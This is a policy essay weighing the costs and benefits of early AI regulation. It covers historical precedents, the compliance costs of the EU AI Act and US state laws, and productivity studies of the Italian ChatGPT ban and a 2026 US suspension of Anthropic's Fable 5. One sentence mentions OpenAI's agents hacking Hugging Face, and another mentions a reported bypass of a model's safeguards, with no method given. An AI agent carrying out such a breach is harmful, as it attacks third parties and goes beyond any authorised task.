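Opponents of early AI rules cite the American internet more than any other case. The Cato Institute argues that a light-touch approach is one reason seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Clinton administration announced in 1997 that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, but it also added some regulation that year by passing a children's privacy law and rules for removing pirated material.

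The benefits were enormous. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users in 2017 how much they would want to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. It is much harder to know how much of the benefit came from the policy. The law professor Anupam Chander gives a lot of credit to Section 230 and weak privacy law. But the European Union gave websites similar, somewhat narrower protection in 2000 and didn't produce companies of the same size. America also had a large single market, plenty of venture capital and a network that the government had paid to build. Start-ups also benefited from heavy regulation of telephone companies. Federal rules had forced those companies to let customers plug in their own equipment, and dial-up providers didn't pay the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid.

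Critics blame the same policy for the loss of privacy, for harassment and scams, and for social media's effects on children. Some of the harm seems real. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does after a job loss. The students seemed to suffer from comparing themselves with others, which a lawsuit over someone's post would not have fixed. Facebook didn't exist in 1996, so a stricter law that year might have prevented some harms but missed this one completely.

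That supports the argument for waiting, but Section 230 also shows that a decision not to regulate can become permanent. Congress wrote it for message boards, and it now covers companies with billions of users. Despite years of complaints from both parties, Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in a 2018 law on sex trafficking. People who warn that early rules stay in force after circumstances change should probably have the same concern about early immunities.

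The harms of the 1990s internet were mostly gradual, and a website's operator can change its software overnight. The 1990s internet is therefore a good precedent for leaving most uses of AI alone, but a poor one for handling a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Features that went with good outcomes

| | Could officials loosen the rules? | Did the testers have expertise? | Was there a defined pass mark? | Did people report incidents? |
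|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Slowly | Yes, but much of it sat with the manufacturers | Yes | Yes, widely |
| American nuclear power | They mostly tightened them | Yes | Partly, but it moved during construction | Yes, especially after 1979 |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, within three years | Yes | Yes, a containment level for each kind of experiment | Yes, for laboratory accidents |
| Modified crops in Europe | Hardly | Yes, but governments could ignore them | On paper | Some monitoring after approval |
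| The 1990s internet | There were few to loosen | No testers | None | No general system |

Officials set rules for recombinant DNA, nuclear power and modified crops before they understood the dangers. The clearest difference is that only the NIH, which oversaw recombinant DNA research, could easily loosen its rules later. A testing law for AI could copy this by letting an agency drop a test once several generations of models had passed it without trouble.

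Expertise seems necessary but not sufficient. European scientists had the expertise but governments ignored them, while the FAA had to rely on Boeing for much of its own. A defined pass mark helps only if it stays the same long enough for companies to meet it and if products that pass can be sold.

Incident reporting meets the least opposition. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. This lets airlines learn from near misses instead of crashes. Reporting takes effort to maintain, and IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. The investor Elad Gil, who thinks it is too early to regulate AI, still accepts a reporting duty like aviation's (Gil, in *AI Regulation*).

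The five cases don't prove that these features caused the good outcomes, because the cases differ from each other in more than five ways. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safe, airliners fail often enough to learn from, and nuclear plants are huge building projects, which tend to run late whatever the rules. Someone who chose railways, asbestos and leaded petrol instead could reach a different conclusion, probably that governments waited far too long.

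Advocates on both sides also choose their examples selectively. The Cato Institute praises the internet and leaves out aviation. Gil relies on nuclear power and drugs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified several new reactor designs since 1997, including the AP1000 built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, although Gil claims it has approved none since the 1970s. Vogtle's price would have been better evidence for Gil's case, since the two reactors cost roughly $35 billion against an early estimate of $14 billion.

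Supporters of testing do the same. In the memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that America vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, so it should vet AI. Sexton doesn't weigh what the nuclear rules cost, and leaves out gene technology, which offers both the best example of careful early rules and one of the worst. Cars are a bad example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government checks some of them afterwards. Amodei's comparison with aviation has a different problem. Airliners became safe over decades as investigators studied crashes, and early testing of frontier models is meant to avoid having to learn that way.

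## What AI laws already in force have cost

Frontier developers already have to follow some AI laws, so estimates of what such rules cost no longer have to rely entirely on the regulation of aircraft and medicines. But the record is short, because the European Union could not fine a model developer under its AI Act until August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

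### What the laws require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every such company must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. *Article 55* of the Act requires companies to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies must also reduce any systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents, but they don't need anyone's approval before release.

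Most of the detail on how to comply with Article 55 is in a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs it completes a full risk assessment before release and brings in outside evaluators, or explains why an exception applies. By the day of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. A company can therefore release a model once its own tests are finished, without waiting for official review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

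Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. EU law requires companies to test models before release, but they don't need permission to release them.

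It is less clear that anyone will check the tests properly. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

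California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

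SB 53 doesn't require models to pass any specific test. If a company's framework promises to check whether a model can help make biological weapons, the state can hold the company to that promise. A company with a vaguer framework has less to do. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The EU could fine the same company $300 million.

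The first version of New York's RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, would have gone beyond disclosure by barring the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to amend it. The final law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, so the duties could grow without new legislation.

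Illinois's SB 315 is similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among these state bills that companies should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, but perhaps months after the model went on sale.

| Law | When it applies | Must developers test before release? | Outside check |
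|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, but they don't need approval | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Only as their own framework promises | They must disclose whether they used one |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with a new state oversight office |
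| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Mainly a duty to adopt and publish a framework | Yearly audit from 2028 |

The laws also define incidents differently. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, and the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified. California gives companies 15 days, but its definition of an incident is as narrow as the one in Anthropic's framework, so the attack might not have counted. New York will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but that won't help much if companies don't have to report the event.

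### What it costs a frontier developer to comply

The most detailed estimate for large models is from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, with the lowest share for the largest models.

For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the researchers assumed that a company would need five extra people for three months to run internal evaluations, which would cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. They added about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, a set of written procedures for checking the company's own work. For a model a hundred times larger, longer and more expensive evaluations raise the total from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million. Investment rises from about €61 million to €2 billion, so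 compliance costs are a smaller share of it.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it called its own figures back-of-the-envelope. It priced a 2023 draft that it considered the harshest on the table, which should make the estimate too high for the law that passed. But there are also reasons to think it is too low:

- The investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a company can use again for its next model. If a quarter of the hardware cost belongs to each model, the share for the largest one rises from 0.07% to about 0.26%.
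- The estimate leaves out work that companies were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, so there may be more new work than The Future Society assumed.
- Chips get cheaper but lawyers and testers don't. Complying for a model at the EU's threshold cost about €1 million on these assumptions, against an investment of €234 million. If the same model now takes a tenth of the investment, the share is about 4%.

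OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or $13.4 billion at a yearly rate. If it put ten of the largest models a year through this process, at The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million (about $1.6 million) each, compliance would take up about 0.12% of that spending. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the share would be 1.2%.

The cost might matter to a smaller developer. One with $500 million in revenue that releases two such models a year would spend 0.6% of its revenue on compliance, or 6% if the estimate is ten times too low. The American state laws put their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the EU's rules on systemic risk have no minimum revenue. The European code offers small companies simplified ways to comply, which matters more as cheaper models cross the 10²⁵ threshold.

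The cost of the state laws can only be estimated roughly, from the duties they impose. If a developer assigns ten people to SB 53, at $400,000 each including overheads, it spends $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Ten people seems generous for one framework, a report with each model and some summaries for the state. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. Because those companies were already doing some of the work, the law presumably adds well under $4 million a year to their costs, and also adds less protection.

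### How 17% became €31 billion

In 2021 the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated for the European Commission that complying with the proposed AI Act could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. This is the best-known number about the Act, but it has little to do with frontier models. The estimate was for "high-risk" systems, and the examples in the Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. It also assumed that a company did none of the required work already.

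Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the 17% estimate to calculate a cost for the whole economy. His *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also warned that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The researchers who produced the 17% estimate objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied it by an upper estimate of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. A €31 billion cost would imply total investment of about €180 billion.

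But CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15%. At 10%, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion, and lower still after accounting for companies that already do some of the work.

Mueller's figure of €400,000 for a small business has a similar origin. CEPS had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from nothing, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS thinks Mueller added the two highest numbers. A company that already has such a system, or that makes a second product, would pay much less.

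Commission staff said that counting the quality system would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to a Wired article excerpted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller reasonably replied that the real argument was over how many systems would count as high-risk. In Tech Monitor, Mueller asked why the law was necessary if the Commission was right, and a spokesperson answered that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' good will. Both have a point. A rule that mostly repeats what companies already do costs them little, but it helps only by changing the few that don't or by keeping the others from stopping.

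Mueller was also right that the number of high-risk systems was uncertain. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Munich examined 106 business uses of AI, classed 18% as high-risk and couldn't classify another 40%. If those proportions held across the economy, and companies had to start from nothing, Mueller's method would put the cost between €6 billion and €18 billion. That is still far below €31 billion, but several times the figure based on CEPS's assumption. The sample came from large companies' business functions and may not be typical. The 40% is the more worrying number, because a company that can't tell which rules apply has to pay a lawyer to find out or assume the strictest ones do.

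People dropped the qualifications on the 17% figure as they repeated it. A headline in DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* presented it as a share of total AI investment costs, and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has the larger number in its title. Anyone who uses either figure to argue against a testing law for frontier models is citing a cost estimate for a different law, whose high-risk rules companies don't have to follow yet.

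### Why Europe postponed the broad rules

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published a law postponing them. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

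According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" because the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products. The new law also replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning, narrows the definition of a safety component, and extends some of the relief for small businesses to slightly larger ones. But it also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

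This is strong evidence for opponents of broad early rules. The EU imposed duties on a huge range of products before anyone had worked out what would count as compliance, and it acknowledges that this mistake cost companies money. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but for eight months nobody could be sure it would pass, so cautious companies had to prepare for the original deadline, which was then postponed by sixteen months.

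The postponement also weakens the claim that nobody can fix a bad law. The EU corrected this one less than two years after it entered into force, before most of its duties had started. In 2025, Colorado also delayed its own broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring. Postponing a rule is presumably easier than repealing one that an agency has enforced for ten years.

The EU kept to its timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules concern a few large companies, and their code of practice was ready, although only a few weeks before the duties began. Narrow rules seem easier to get working on time, even in a system that struggled badly with broad ones.

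Surveys of start-ups mostly concern the broad rules too. In late 2022, appliedAI and several European AI associations asked 113 start-ups about the draft AI Act. Half thought it would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. A third expected their products to be high-risk, at least twice the share the Commission had predicted. These were expectations about an unfinished law, from companies that chose to answer. Some that considered leaving may have stayed, and others may have left without mentioning it in the survey. Someone would have to follow up with the same 113 companies to find out.

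### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited for several AI products. At the time, companies and regulators mostly cited laws other than the AI Act, which people often blame for the delays.

| Product | First launch | Arrival in the EU | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
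| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that read images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded companies based in the EU | Meta called European regulation unpredictable, and data protection seems to have been the main issue |
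| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear, but Britain had to wait too |

Google can't have held back Bard in the spring of 2023 to comply with the AI Act, which didn't enter into force until August 2024 and whose duties for general-purpose models began a year after that. The Act could have contributed to the later delays, since a company might delay a product because it expects a law to take effect. But there is some reason for caution even about those, because Sora reached the EU and Britain in the same month, and Britain has its own version of the EU's data protection law but no AI Act.

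Apple's stated reason for the delay may not be the full one. The company was fighting the Commission over the Digital Markets Act and had an interest in showing customers what they lost because of the law. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain some of the delay. Five months without a product is still a loss if people wanted it, whichever law was responsible, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of what AI safety tests cost.

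OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe at the same time as elsewhere, on 7 August 2025, five days after the new rules started to apply. This is only one small piece of evidence, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, but it does show that having to evaluate and document a model need not keep it out of Europe.

### The case against state laws

In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, Joshua Levine argues that the largest costs never appear in a compliance budget. In the short run, a state pays to administer a rule and companies produce less. In the long run, some products never exist because the rule discouraged people from trying to make them. Levine worries most about laws that regulate the technology itself, such as Colorado's, and about any rule requiring approval each time a company alters a model or uses it for a new task. A factory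 that adjusts its robots every week couldn't operate under such an approval rule.

Opportunity cost is a reasonable way to think about the problem, but Levine doesn't estimate it for any state law. Levine's main evidence is a comparison of the United States with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest, 36 were American and 3 European. Venture capital investment in start-ups in 2023 was 165% greater in the United States than in the EU. Levine considers Europe's approach to regulation a key cause of these gaps.

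The comparison can't show how much of the gap regulation caused. America's lead in technology is decades older than the AI Act, and it was already large when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The American economy was also about one and a half times as big as the EU's in 2023, and adjusting for that shrinks the gap in venture capital from 165% to roughly 75%. Some of the remaining gap may well be due to regulation, since European deals fell after the data protection law. The rest could come from European pension funds investing less in start-ups, twenty-odd national markets with different languages, or successful European founders moving to California. Market value is an especially poor measure, because the big American companies earn a good part of their money in Europe, under European rules.

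Comparing states would be a better way to study state laws. California regulates more than most states and is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, though this doesn't show that its rules are harmless, because both companies were there before SB 53. Moving to Texas wouldn't help them much if they still wanted Californian customers. Levine similarly points out that large states' rules can shape products everywhere. A simple comparison of states could therefore also miss the cost, since a rule in California may slow down a company in Ohio.

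Levine also devotes just one sentence to withheld products, saying that the EU AI Act was already discouraging leading developers from launching in Europe. The paper came out in June 2025, two months before the Act's duties on those developers began.

The number of bills is another weak measure of cost. Levine cites a count by the consulting firm Multistate.ai of more than 600 state AI bills in 2024, and notes that fewer than 100 became law. Many of those laws order a study or ban fake pornography and election deepfakes, so they cost model developers very little. The paper's argument applies best to the few that regulate models or their uses. It doesn't establish much about SB 53, which California passed three months later with far lighter duties.

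Other critics also object to the lighter laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst state AI policies and warned of mountains of paperwork. The paperwork in the final act looks small for a developer with over $500 million in revenue, especially one that has already written the same documents for California. The stronger objection is that state requirements might diverge. A developer can use one framework in five states that have the same framework requirement, but might have to hire five auditors if each state required a different audit. New York's regulator will be able to add its own rules from January, so this could become a real cost soon.

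### What data would show an effect

Researchers could learn a lot about the effects of the EU's AI Act by comparing launch dates in the EU and Britain. Both places have similar data protection rules, so if developers began launching in Britain first, that would suggest something else was delaying products in the EU. One possible cause is the Digital Markets Act, but it applies only to large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. If a developer outside that group began to launch late in the EU but not in Britain, the AI Act would be the most likely explanation. However, there are only a few frontier developers, and their release dates depend on many other things. In 2026 the American government delayed some models, which will make that year's dates hard to interpret.

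Developers know what they spend on compliance, but a total would be misleading because OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models before any law required it. A useful account would separate the tests a company would have run anyway from those it added for a regulator, and count the days between the end of testing and release. Illinois's audits could provide some of this information from 2028 if the state asked for it. Economists could also look for companies that stay just below the thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, or $500 million in revenue, as French firms did with the 50-employee threshold.

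There will be less evidence on benefits. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of reported safety incidents, without naming the companies. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that the first summary may contain almost nothing, which could mean either that the models were safe or that the definition missed what went wrong. It would be more informative to know how often a required assessment led a company to delay a model, add a safeguard or cancel a release. The full reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office should contain some of those decisions, but companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The European Commission could publish a yearly count of these decisions without revealing company secrets.

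## What happened when governments cut off access to an AI model

People don't miss a model they have never used, so it is hard to measure what they lose when one arrives late. They do notice when a model they already use disappears. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Fable 5, for 19 days. Both actions created unintended experiments in which researchers could compare people who lost a tool on a known date with similar people whose tools stayed the same.

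### Italy, April 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It acted under the GDPR, not an AI safety law. OpenAI responded to the privacy complaints, and the authority lifted the block in late April.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, had a first result before the ban ended. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they studied more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, the chance that an Italian developer published a new software release fell by about half, then recovered. They suspected that developers had spent those days finding ways around the ban, because Italians' use of tools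 for bypassing internet blocks jumped.

The 50% fall is weaker evidence than it seems. On a normal day, only about 24 in 1,000 of these developers published a release, and that fell to roughly 12. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

A year later the economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days on either side of the ban. Losing ChatGPT had no significant effect overall on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' code, though they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to do some productive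 work on GitHub in the first two working days of the ban, and the effect shrank after that. ChatGPT may have been holding them back, either because they struggled to spot the wrong answers it often gave about code in 2023 or because it distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it. They found that Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Once ChatGPT returned, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more. ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

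The longer study is a better guide to the effect of a month's delay, since four days is hardly enough time to finish a piece of software. If activity on GitHub tracks real output, a 6.4% loss over 20 working days is about 1.3 days of work per developer. But a longer study also leaves more time for something unrelated to change in one country, and neither number deserves much confidence because the two teams disagree on whether beginners gained or lost.

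The Italian figures are also dated. In 2023, developers typically asked a chatbot for a piece of code and pasted it in, and they could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, throughout the ban. Developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so four weeks without any such tool would presumably disrupt their work much more.

### The United States, June and July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. Under the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up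 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public could still wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

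The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system by order anyway, because officials would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the courts would stop them if they had neither.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of security partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. In the preceding weeks, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards.

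At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals from using the Fable and Mythos models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

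The government was worried about a reported way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Officials did need a statute, as Just Security had said, but they already had one for exports. Anthropic complied the same day, before any court could consider whether the order was lawful.

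On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to a small group. It had been showing them to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger the release. It had not expected to start with around 20 partners and to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

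**30 June and 1 July.** The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an extra filter.

**9 July.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone, 13 days after the limited release. The Commerce Department had approved the wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

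GPT-5.6 was a much closer case to licensing than Fable 5, though people often describe both that way. OpenAI waited for officials to agree before offering GPT-5.6 to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing anyone's permission and then had to withdraw it, which makes the directive an ex post rule, even though no known harm had occurred.

The concern about Fable 5 may also have been a false alarm. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models already on sale could reproduce the results in the report that worried the government. It adds that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. Still, a weakness that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason for a worldwide shutdown, and if the government had better evidence, it did not include it in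 the letter.

### What developers lost with Fable 5

When Fable 5 was suspended, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard University used the suspension to test whether this gap mattered in real work. Hua tracked pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to a software project. Merging a pull request means accepting the change into the code. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could see which model a developer had used.

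The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. For each group, Hua measured the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days, then averaged the differences between the periods with Fable 5 and the period without it. In a hypothetical case where the Fable 5 users merged 94% before the shutdown, 92% during it and 93% afterwards, while the other group's rate stayed the same, the differences would be 2 points and 1 point. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 would be their average, 1.5 points.

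The real estimate was 1.4 points and was not statistically significant. The table shows it with some of Hua's other results. The last column is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Effect of having access to Fable 5 | Estimate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| The same, scaled to pull requests that actually used Fable 5 | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |
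| The same, counting all pull requests and giving each developer equal weight | +3.6 | +0.1 to +7.1 |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Closed without merging | −0.5 | −3.0 to +2.1 |
| Merged but reversed within 30 days | 0.0 | −0.4 to +0.4 |

The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned. Hua doesn't treat this as an estimate of the suspension's effect, because there was no reliable comparison group for pull requests.

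Like the studies of other industries, this one assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. To bias the result, something else would have had to affect only the Fable 5 users, and only from 12 June to 1 July, which seems unlikely. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 existed. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should be zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is consistent with zero. But the difference was also larger than the effect the study was looking for, so the suspension alone could not have revealed a small benefit.

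Merge rates are also an imprecise measure. The developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 percentage points. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, the person who wrote the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied, but not that the code was good or took less time to write.

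The developers also had only three days to get used to Fable 5 before the suspension. After it returned, just 27% of their pull requests named it, perhaps partly because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it for the first week. The estimate relied on only about 7% of their pull requests from the suspension, because the rest had no line crediting the tool.

Hua therefore also studied five ordinary upgrades in 2026, in which 1,208 developers chose to move to a newer Anthropic model. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, with a much narrower interval of −1.9 to +0.2. In a similar comparison over six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). This doesn't rule out a gain of 10%, which would be valuable. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already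 do.

This is decent evidence that holding back one new model for a few weeks does little harm to ordinary programmers. Critics who argue that a 30-day review would reduce productivity would need to show losses elsewhere.

### Why 19 days can't put a price on a long delay

Fable 5's users had a very close substitute in Opus 4.8, whose technical report Anthropic had published only 12 days before releasing Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also available. A rule that delayed every developer's models for a year would remove the substitutes along with the new model.

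The loss also grows faster than the delay. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months, and each one lets people do 5% more work. A person who loses the newest generation for 19 days then loses about one day's work. If a rule makes every model a year late, people are always three generations behind and lose about 15% of their work, or nearly eight weeks a year. The delay is 19 times as long, but the loss is more than 50 times as large. The 5% is invented, and Hua's results suggest it may be too high for routine programming, but the same arithmetic applies to any steady improvement.

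Companies also take time to find new uses for a better model. A hospital can't redesign how it handles patient records in three days, even though a developer can swap one model for another in that time. Benefits that depend on this kind of reorganisation wouldn't show up in a study of June 2026, but they could be the largest loss from a long delay.

The Italian studies also have a bias in the other direction, because they measured some disruption that a planned delay would avoid. A sudden shutdown interrupts work that people have already started, whereas nobody has built anything on a model that is still under review.

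Neither country's studies covered the people who probably lost the most, the security teams using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. American teams lost access for two weeks, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. The harm from the suspension includes any weaknesses those teams would have found and fixed in that time, which can't be measured from ordinary programmers' pull requests.

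### Other costs people have claimed

New frontier releases did not stop after 12 June, when Anthropic warned that they would essentially halt if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and Axios reported new versions from Meta and SpaceXAI in the same week as the public release of GPT-5.6. The warning may still have been right, because officials never applied the standard to every company. A company might also have postponed a model without announcing it.

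Anthropic must have lost some revenue, but neither of its two statements gives a figure. If a frontier model leads the market for six months, a 19-day suspension takes up about a tenth of that time. But many customers stayed with the company. During the suspension, about 75% of the pull requests in Hua's group of former Fable 5 users named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Everyone in that group was using Anthropic's coding tool, so the data can't show how many other customers left.

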